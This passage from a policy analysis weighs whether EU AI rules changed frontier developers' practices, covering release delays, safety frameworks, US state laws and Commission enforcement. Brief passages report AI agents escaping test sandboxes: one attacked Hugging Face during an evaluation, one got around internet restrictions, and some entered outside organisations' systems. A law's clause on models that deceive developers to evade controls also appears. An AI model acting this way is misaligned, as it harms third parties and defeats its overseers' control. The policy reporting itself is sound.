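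### Whether the European market still counts

If American developers want foreign customers enough to bargain for them, those customers should also give the EU some power as a regulator. Leicht comes closest to answering this point in *Cut Off*. Traditional software companies could serve another customer at almost no cost, so they wanted every market. A frontier developer has to use scarce computing power for each customer, so serving Europe leaves less to sell elsewhere. Leicht concludes that the power of a large market is "strongly diminished", though not entirely reversed.

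If the developer in the earlier illustration, which earns €8 billion a year in Europe, could use the same chips to earn €7 billion elsewhere, leaving would cost it only €1 billion. It would still follow the rule on training, which cost €0.4 billion to apply everywhere. It would leave over that rule only if it could replace more than 95% of its European profit. With a rule that cost €3 billion, it would leave if it could replace just over 62%. Scarce computing power therefore weakens the EU most when its rules are expensive, and gives developers little reason to leave over rules that cost little to follow.

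The same scarcity reduces the leverage that countries would gain from the purchase contracts Leicht recommends, since a developer with too few chips does not need another large customer. Electricity and data-centre sites remain more useful as leverage because they help relieve the shortage.

This reply doesn't answer his political objection, because Washington might protect a developer from European fines no matter how much the company wanted European customers. But Washington would have at least as much reason to retaliate if Europe withheld lithography machines. Offers of energy and sites are less likely to provoke retaliation, since American companies gain from them too.

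## Do developers change their conduct everywhere, only in Europe, or not at all?

A company that dislikes a European rule can change its product everywhere, change or withhold it only in Europe, or carry on as before. Frontier developers have done all of these, depending on the rule. The best evidence is about withheld models, because anyone can see when a model goes on sale in a country. Outsiders know much less about how the companies train and test their models.

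### Models that reached Europe late or never

The figures that Smith used against new British rules come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers counted the models that reached the EU or Britain later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

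The four companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26% and 15%. Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model available, and Britons never did, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. People in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked first, but software developers there got access through an API on the same day as Americans.

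GovAI examined the causes of 68 delays and non-releases. That is almost the sum of 11% and 7% of 375, so a model that was late in both places probably counts twice. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as scarce computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Image, audio and video functions had more problems than text functions.

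GovAI's study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but companies commonly blame it, along with data protection rules and the EU's competition rules for digital markets (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). A company that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame regulation for a delay with several causes. GovAI relied on public sources, including the companies' own explanations, so its figure of 56 may be somewhat too high.

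Britain kept much the same data protection law after it left the EU, yet it had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. In April 2025, for example, the Irish data protection authority announced an investigation into the use of EU users' public posts on X to train AI. Slaughter and May, a law firm, lists the case among the obstacles to launching AI products in the EU. Companies seem to respond to how regulators act as well as to the text of the law, which supports Leicht's view that enforcement matters more.

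GovAI's report has not gone through formal peer review. The period it covers ends before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, and only the last ten months of that period fall after the duties on general-purpose models took effect. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warn enforcement of the Act could create new barriers.

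Delays had become rarer by the end of the period. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model from the EU or Britain. Gaps in access came from models, such as Mythos, that companies offered only to selected organisations, and later from US export controls. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

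A delay shows that a company treated Europe separately, but not whether it then changed the product for Europeans, persuaded the regulator that no change was needed, or waited for clearer guidance. On-time releases are just as hard to interpret, because the company might have complied worldwide or the rules might have required very little. The study is therefore better evidence of how European rules delayed Europeans' access to models than of what the rules changed elsewhere.

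### Companies that mention the AI Act

In a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey, 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. The Brussels Times took the survey as a sign that the Act is spreading. The data come from public disclosures and survey answers from companies in 11 sectors, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*.

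Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that only 13% of the 2,973 companies surveyed have a formal framework for governing AI, and that 53% of those cite the Act. That makes about 205 companies. Roughly 96 of them, or 3% of the whole sample, are based outside the EU, including about 34 in the United States. The foundation itself calls the effect "not yet broad-based".

Companies outside the EU that cite the Act do better than EU companies on some basics, such as board oversight of AI and openness about data. But the Act may not be the cause, since a large company with many compliance staff is more likely both to have such policies and to mention foreign laws. The Act also binds many of these companies through their European business, so they are not all acting voluntarily, although the opening of Hajdari's article suggests they are.

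These figures are even weaker evidence about frontier models, because most companies in a survey this broad use AI or build it into their products. A bank can cite the Act in its annual report without any effect on how OpenAI trains a model. Citing the Act is also weak evidence of what a company does in practice. Only 12.4% of the companies have a policy that requires a person to review individual AI decisions, and 72% conduct no assessment of AI's impacts, according to Thomson Reuters. The foundation says that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI aligned themselves with parts of the Code of Practice to keep their access to the European market. That is a plausible motive for signing, but it doesn't show what the companies did differently afterwards.

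*Studying AI Act Mentions* searched more than five million records on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and found about 1,500 that mention the Act, or roughly three in every 10,000. In many of these, developers claim compliance, pass responsibility to users or say that the Act does not apply. A few document changes to files that support compliance. But developers can follow a law without naming it, and most models on the site are far too small for the Act's stricter duties.

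The public summary of training content is a better test, because the AI Act created the requirement to publish one. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reviewed what developers had published by August 2026. Even the published summaries were hard to find. The researchers came across Google's and Anthropic's pages by accident, and OpenAI had put its summary inside a general help page about the Act.

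The summaries are good evidence that the Act changed what developers publish, and people outside Europe can read them. But a summary describes data the developer has already used, and nothing suggests that writing one led a developer to choose different data.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

An order against a named product makes it easier to see what a company changed in response. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making several changes.

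The changes applied to different groups of people. Users in Italy had to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. People across Europe could use a new form to object to OpenAI training on their data. During the same weeks, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training. OpenAI said it had worked on this setting for months, so the Italian order may have only hastened its release.

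Italy got a quick response from OpenAI without having a frontier developer or an AI law, but most of the changes applied only in Europe, and OpenAI kept the same underlying models in service. The forms and age checks were easy to confine to one region, as Siegmann and Anderljung's account of late forking would predict.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Governments on several continents reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. The European Commission opened one in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports.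 California's attorney general was also investigating.

X first limited image generation on the platform to paying users. In mid-January it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, a restriction that applied to all users worldwide. It also stopped users from generating new images of real people in such clothing, but only in countries where those images are illegal. Journalists who tested Grok afterwards could still obtain sexualised images in some cases, so the change was smaller than the announcement suggested.

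The worldwide restriction is some of the best evidence that pressure from abroad can affect users everywhere. But no single government was solely responsible for it, and an American state was among those pressing X. X also faced widespread public anger, which gave it a reason to act in countries whose governments had done nothing.

The known changes were to filters and access, and there is no sign that xAI retrained the model in response. The EU later banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, effective from 2 December 2026. If regulators accept a filter as compliance, a company could still apply it only in Europe.

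### Safety frameworks before and after August 2025

The Grok images visibly harmed identifiable people, but the risks that most concern safety researchers, such as help with biological weapons, are harder to see in a finished product. Evidence that companies manage these risks differently has to come mainly from their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do about them. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, less than a month after the Code of Practice appeared.

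Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised frameworks, and four more made the promise later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty had not kept the promise.

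More than half of the frameworks date from 2025 (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). The companies at Seoul had promised to publish theirs by the Paris summit in February 2025, several months before the EU's Code was ready, so the increase may not be due to the EU.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code's measures with the frameworks companies had in place that autumn. The dates of the American frameworks show that little had changed in direct response to the Code by then.

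| Developer | Framework in autumn 2025 | Date of that version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 14 July 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |

Only xAI and Google DeepMind had issued new versions of their frameworks since the duties began, and xAI had already published a draft in February. Meta had a framework even though it refused to sign the Code. Having a framework is therefore weak evidence of European influence.

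*International AI Safety Report 2025* found that most later frameworks concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and autonomous behaviour by models. The Commission also expects developers of the most advanced models to address "harmful manipulation", the use of AI to influence people's beliefs or behaviour in damaging ways. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but in May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026).

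California's law on frontier models does not list manipulation among its catastrophic risks, so the EU is the more likely reason that manipulation returned. Google DeepMind also added harmful manipulation to the September 2025 version of its framework, although it credited its own research. These additions are probably the best evidence that the Code influenced the companies' safety frameworks. If they lead to new tests, those will cover the same models that the companies sell outside Europe. But the additions do not show that either company has changed a model because of what it found.

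### Model reports and outside testing

Before the Code existed, frontier developers were already publishing reports on new models, often called system cards. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says the company has for years tested models before release, published system cards and invited outside experts to take part. The Code added a report to the AI Office, but the public cannot easily compare that report with what a company would have written anyway.

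Even a detailed report can leave out important choices. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. A developer could adopt the Code's format and still stop testing at the same point as before.

Outside testing also began before the Code; AISI announced its first pre-release tests in February 2024. The Code requires signatories to undergo independent evaluation, including after a model's release, if they can find qualified assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this requirement as an emerging source of consistency, but warns that qualified assessors may be scarce. It adds that developers keep considerable control over the terms of an evaluation, and that assessors who need access to the next model may feel pressure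 to soften their conclusions.

The US government has also encouraged outside testing. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Central, a newsletter. CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. In September six companies signed a White House accord that calls for independent auditors and a board committee to oversee their work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says the accord is voluntary and followed several incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests. Meta signed the accord, although it had rejected the European code.

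More testing does not always mean that the public learns more. METR has run pilot assessments with evaluators working inside a developer and shared its full findings with the company before publishing anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that if a developer discloses only that a review took place, outsiders cannot judge whether the developer fixed the problems.

### What the companies credit to Europe

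OpenAI said in a July 2026 article that it had strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework". Most of the safety practices it cites predate the Code, including the Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023. In its May announcement, OpenAI said that its newer governance framework shows how its practices "align with" the Code and California's law. That wording fits equally well whether OpenAI changed its practices or only described existing ones under new headings.

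OpenAI credits Europe more specifically for its work on labelling AI-generated content, which a separate EU code covers. It says that, consistent with its commitments under that code, it is working to extend labelling to more types of content, including text. It is already adding audio to a system that covered images. OpenAI does not limit this work to Europe, so the labels could reach users worldwide. They would help people recognise AI-generated content but do little about hacking or weapons.

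When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code of Practice, it said the required safety frameworks "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Shortly before California's law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a compliance framework for that law "and other regulatory requirements". It said much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed for years.

Companies like to present a new law as confirmation of what they already do, because it makes them look responsible. CSET says the Code's safety chapter sets a standard "far beyond current industry practices". If CSET is right, signatories have either changed their practices a good deal or not yet met the standard. Public documents are not enough to tell which is true of each company.

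### Separating the Code from other causes

The Code's effect is hard to judge partly because the Code resembles what the companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's safety measures with existing industry practice in the month the Code appeared. OpenAI says it contributed to the Code. Where the Code matches a company's practice, the company may have influenced the EU instead of the other way round.

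California's law took effect five months after the European duties. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers, shows how closely the two overlap. It is based mainly on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on California's law and existing company policies. If a developer published a framework like this in January 2026, nobody outside the company could tell which law had prompted it. Complying with the second law may also have required little extra work.

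Comparing Meta with signatories such as Google does not show whether the AI Act changed developers' conduct, because Meta refused to sign the Code but still has to obey the Act. If Meta and Google both improve their risk assessments, the Act might have influenced both, or neither.

The EU may also have kept companies from weakening their practices. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recalls that OpenAI openly supported licensing powerful models in 2023, but the US government has since opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Without the Code, some developers might have published or tested less as the political pressure eased. A before-and-after comparison would miss this effect because the companies' conduct would look unchanged.

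Anthropic made a similar argument for California's law, saying that legal duties stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition grows. The benefit would probably be greatest for developers with weaker practices. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, quotes the law's finding that major developers already published frameworks but some reported too little or too inconsistently. A European duty could likewise bring weaker developers closer to the leaders, even if it changed little at OpenAI or Anthropic.

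### A dropped pledge and paused training

Signing the Code did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing one of its strongest promises. In February 2026, about seven months after saying it would sign, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had described as voluntary and separate from its compliance framework.

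The Code still requires Anthropic to consider whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable when deciding whether to develop, release and use it. But Anthropic initially judges what is acceptable, and the Commission could not yet enforce the rules when the company changed its policy. The change is good evidence that the Code did not preserve Anthropic's voluntary commitments, but weaker evidence about what the AI Office could achieve now.

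The most substantial changes to training in 2026 followed accidents. In July OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. It later paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and then paused other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

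These decisions affected how the companies build models, which European rules have not clearly done. The AI Act does not appear to have prompted OpenAI's pauses, although some of the decisions came within weeks of 2 August, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI had already discovered the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and reports attribute the pauses to what its agents had done.

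## Have other legislators copied the European rules?

European rules can also affect frontier developers if other legislatures copy them, especially those of the American states where the companies are based. By July 2026, three states had passed laws on frontier models that impose duties similar to those in the EU's Code of Practice. But most of these duties seem to come from earlier American bills and the companies' own practice, and few countries outside the EU have copied the AI Act.

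### Three state laws and the Code

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 that July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

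| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
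| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 15 days or 72 hours (accounts differ) |
| Outside checks | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions | Developer discloses whether it used any | Developer discloses whether it used any | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 |
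| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

CSIS gives a typical reporting deadline of 15 days for Illinois, while da Costa’s *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* gives 72 hours.

The state laws cover fewer models than the EU's. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by Epoch AI that put three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The number above 10^26 is probably larger, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used in training. Anthropic made none of those three models but published a compliance framework for California's law.

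The states' laws also cover fewer harms than the Code. In California, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The Code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

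SB 53 mostly holds a company to its own promises. It requires a large developer to describe in a framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but sets no standard for how well it must do so. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee handling the bill, as saying that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols". California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it. The European Commission can also challenge a developer's methods as inadequate, and its maximum fine for the largest companies can be more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

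California goes further than the EU in one important respect. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). This duty applies even to models that a company never releases, which EU law may not reach. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

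### Where the shared duties came from

The duty to have a safety framework comes from the Code, not the AI Act itself, and companies had been publishing such documents since 2023. California's legislature had also tried to require them before the Code existed. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have made developers adopt a safety protocol before training a model, install a way to shut it down and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI, which they published in June 2025.

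The legislature's analysis of SB 53 (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025) traces the bill to that report and to SB 1047. It quotes supporters who say that published frameworks match commitments the companies had already made voluntarily, and it does not mention the EU. European influence is still possible, because supporters had little to gain by calling the bill European, but the origins given in the analysis can explain the main duties without any European source.

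Incident reporting is the duty most likely to have had some European influence. The AI Act included it in 2024, but so did SB 1047, with a deadline of 72 hours, and the Californian experts recommended it too. SB 53's usual deadline is 15 days, which is also the longest deadline in the Code. The bill already contained this deadline in its version of 8 July 2025, two days before the final Code appeared. Drafts of the Code were public by then, so Californian legislators could have borrowed the figure, but neither analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives a source for it.

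The proposals for outside audits have mainly American origins. In July 2025 the same committee proposed yearly audits from 2030, citing the experts' report. By September, legislators had removed the audits to satisfy opponents and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York also dropped an audit requirement from its bill. Illinois kept one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the other two states have no equivalent. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Illinois lawmakers clarified who could act as an auditor and how to protect company secrets, partly in response to Anthropic.

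The Illinois audit differs from the Code's requirement. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, an auditor in Illinois checks whether the developer has met its duties on safety frameworks. The Code calls for outsiders to evaluate the model itself, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

American policy probably influenced Europe's computing threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of the state bills follow it. CSIS says the order also became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their rules for frontier models at around the same time. They settled on a lower figure.

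### How the American states copied one another

Copying between US states is much easier to see than copying from Europe. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York then replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It adopted the same revenue threshold and cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It kept its stricter 72-hour deadline, which Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls a marked departure from California's law. Illinois drew on both laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*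 (2026) says all three share one "core regulatory template".

No comparable borrowing of definitions and figures connects the state laws to the Code. The overlap is in the general duties, as CSIS found when it compared six state bills, the Code's safety chapter, the companies' promises at Seoul and a proposal that Anthropic had written for legislators. Four measures appear in all nine texts:

- a safety framework
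- publication of the framework, often with redactions
- an assessment of the model's risks
- measures to reduce those risks.

In the comparison, which runs to June 2026, modest bills that mirrored what companies already did became law, while the strictest failed. SB 1047 went further than anything the EU seriously considered. European negotiators never considered a mandatory power to shut models down, and experts told CSIS that even European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. An early version of the RAISE Act would have stopped developers from deploying high-risk models in New York, but legislators removed that provision.

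CSIS attributes the similarities to "coevolution" and thinks a Brussels effect is unlikely to explain them. The same few developers lobbied everywhere, and many of the same people and organisations worked on both sides of the Atlantic. For example, Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired one of the working groups that wrote the Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote the Californian experts' report.

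This explanation fits the dates and the legislative record better than the idea that the states copied Europe, but Europe may still have had a weaker influence. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI backed the Illinois bill. Both had signed the Code, so the new state duties would have been less of a burden to them. Siegmann and Anderljung described this route from company practice to foreign law. But both companies also had safety frameworks before the Code existed, so they might have supported these bills anyway.

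### National laws outside the United States

In an early survey, CEPA found that the AI Act was inspiring few other countries. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Peru had two AI laws that resembled the European approach, and seventeen more bills, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is probably the most relevant national law for frontier developers. Parliament passed it in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to identify, assess and reduce the risks of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its implementing decree uses the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must also name a local representative, much as the AI Act requires of developers outside the EU. This gives the Korean authorities someone to contact, but little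 power over a company that refuses to cooperate. CEPA puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about €21,000.

The Korean law also omits much of the European system. According to CEPA, companies with "high-impact" systems file a risk review with the Ministry of Science and ICT but need no outside audit, and the law has no equivalent to the EU's bans.

The other countries have done less that affects frontier models:

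- Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and asks companies to cooperate with the government, but it has no penalties. Its guidance for developers is voluntary.
- Vietnam adopted a general AI law in December 2025, in force since March 2026. Like the AI Act, it sorts AI systems by risk, so its main duties depend on how people use a system rather than on how a developer trained the model.
- Brazil's Senate approved a bill in late 2024 that also sorts systems by risk, and sent it to the lower house. Industry had already weakened some of the provisions on high-risk systems.
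- Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.
- Peru's laws are in force, but they concern the promotion and use of AI more than the training of frontier models.

Vietnam and South Korea show that CEPA slightly underestimated how far European ideas would spread. Its main finding still holds for frontier models since, by Schwab and colleagues' count, only the EU made evaluating them compulsory.

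Norway is adopting the whole AI Act, but it belongs to the European Economic Area and has agreed to apply most of the EU's single-market law, so its adoption is weak evidence of the Act's appeal. Switzerland had a freer choice and decided against a general AI law. It plans limited changes to existing laws to carry out the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

CEPA gives several reasons for the lack of copies: the Act is complicated even for European lawyers, it imposes heavy costs before a product reaches the market, and many governments expect AI to bring more benefits than risks. Copying the Act also brings little reward. Countries that adopted rules like the GDPR's could hope for easier transfers of personal data from Europe, but the AI Act offers no similar benefit to a country that copies its rules on general-purpose models.

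CEPA suggested that a highly publicised failure could still lead governments to use the Act as a template. Governments did not do this in their first responses to the AI incidents of 2026. Britain added a clause to a cybersecurity bill, and the White House arranged a voluntary accord.

### Whether the Act is suited to copying

Some scholars doubt that the AI Act was ever likely to become a world standard. Ben Crum, a political scientist, argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that a theory called experimentalist governance describes the Act's influence better. In this theory, several independent regulators face a new problem without knowing which rules will work. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and borrows what seems useful. On this view, the EU is one of several experimenters and learns as much from other countries as they learn from it.

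Crum argues that, apart from its prohibitions and a few specific duties, the Act mostly sets up procedures and leaves the standards for later. It also contains two systems, with national authorities supervising high-risk uses and the AI Office supervising general-purpose models. A foreign legislator copying the Act would have to decide which system to adopt and then write many of the standards. Crum also expects the AI market to be more fragmented than the market for internet platforms, because customers can replace one model with another and suppliers can adapt AI applications for each country.

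The point about the market is weaker for frontier models, which a few companies train at great expense and sell worldwide. The point about the text can also be answered, because legislators can learn from a law without copying all of it. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argues that the EU's rules and guidance offer "vital lessons" to other countries even as many of them turn away from strict regulation. Crum would probably agree, since he expects other countries to borrow parts of the Act.

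The evidence since he wrote mostly supports him. Biden's threshold informed the European negotiations, South Korea combined a European-style requirement to appoint a representative with an American threshold, and the states kept revising one another's bills. But experimentalist governance also assumes that regulators study the results of different approaches. The states settled on similar texts before anyone could know whether SB 53 worked, and political bargaining explains the removal of audits in California better than any lesson from experience.

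In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) raise a different objection, that copying the Act could do harm by spreading weaker protection of fundamental rights than the EU intends. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to, and protecting fundamental rights is not by itself a basis for new legislation. The Act therefore relies on the EU's power to regulate the single market and treats AI largely as a product safety issue.

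Product safety law usually measures a risk by multiplying the chance of an accident by its severity. This works reasonably well for a machine that might injure its operator, but less well for a hiring tool that puts thousands of applicants at a slight disadvantage, because each harm is small and hard to measure. The Act also gives companies and private standards bodies much of the job of turning broad rights into technical requirements. Another country could copy these rules, see that companies complied with them, and wrongly conclude that its citizens' rights were safe.

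Almada and Radu acknowledge that this is less likely to happen through legislation than through companies applying European standards abroad. Most countries do not share the EU's constitutional limits and can write laws that protect rights directly, though countries with few technical experts might copy the Act anyway. Almada and Radu also worry about the Council of Europe's convention. It could have offered broader protection, but the EU negotiated to bring it into line with the Act.

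The objection is strongest for the Act's high-risk rules. It applies less to the worst dangers from frontier models, such as help with a biological weapon, which fit fairly well into an approach based on likelihood and severity. A country with no AI law could also gain from copying an imperfect one if it kept its existing laws on discrimination and privacy. The American state laws that have spread protect fundamental rights even less than the Act does, because they deal only with catastrophic harm.

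### What a federal law would change

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, which is called pre-emption. Congress could therefore replace the laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single national law, or it could bar states from regulating frontier models and set no national rules itself.

The Trump administration has long wanted to limit state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered, then dropped, a ten-year moratorium on them. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that New York enacted the RAISE Act despite the order.

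In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, it would block state laws on AI development for three years but impose the same core duties on frontier developers nationwide. Such a law would preserve most of what the states have achieved. But states could no longer try out stricter rules, and a foreign government that wanted American law to resemble its own would have to persuade Congress instead of a single state.

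If federal law pre-empted the state laws without imposing similar duties, European law would become more important. Developers would still have to give the AI Office safety frameworks and incident reports, but they would have less reason to apply the same practices to models they did not sell in Europe. If they kept applying them to those models anyway, this would be better evidence of a Brussels effect than any available while the state laws are in force. California would also stop receiving reports on models that companies use only internally, and European law might not require equivalent reports.

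## Will Brussels use its powers against American companies?

By early December 2026, four months after the European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models, it had used them only to ask questions. It had announced no evaluation of a model, no order to a developer and no fine. This record is consistent with either patient work through its procedures or fear of American retaliation.

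### From private talks to formal questions

By August, the duties had applied for a year, which the AI Office had spent in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March in MLex, a legal news service, that according to an AI Office official, larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the summary of training data that the Act requires.

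In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission privately after the incidents but before they published anything, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Officials confirmed this on 31 July, two days before their powers took effect, and left open whether they would "follow up more formally".

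The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described one set, on safety and security, in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers did not receive these questions because they were already in close contact with the Commission.

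The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published their training-data summaries or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026) reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some accounts give 30 as the total for both sets. The Commission has not said how many companies received the safety questions.

The recipients of the information requests were not named until October, when AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Several headlines that month overstated the requests as an investigation. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen listed the same subjects as in August,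 and in November she still spoke of investigations as a possible next step.

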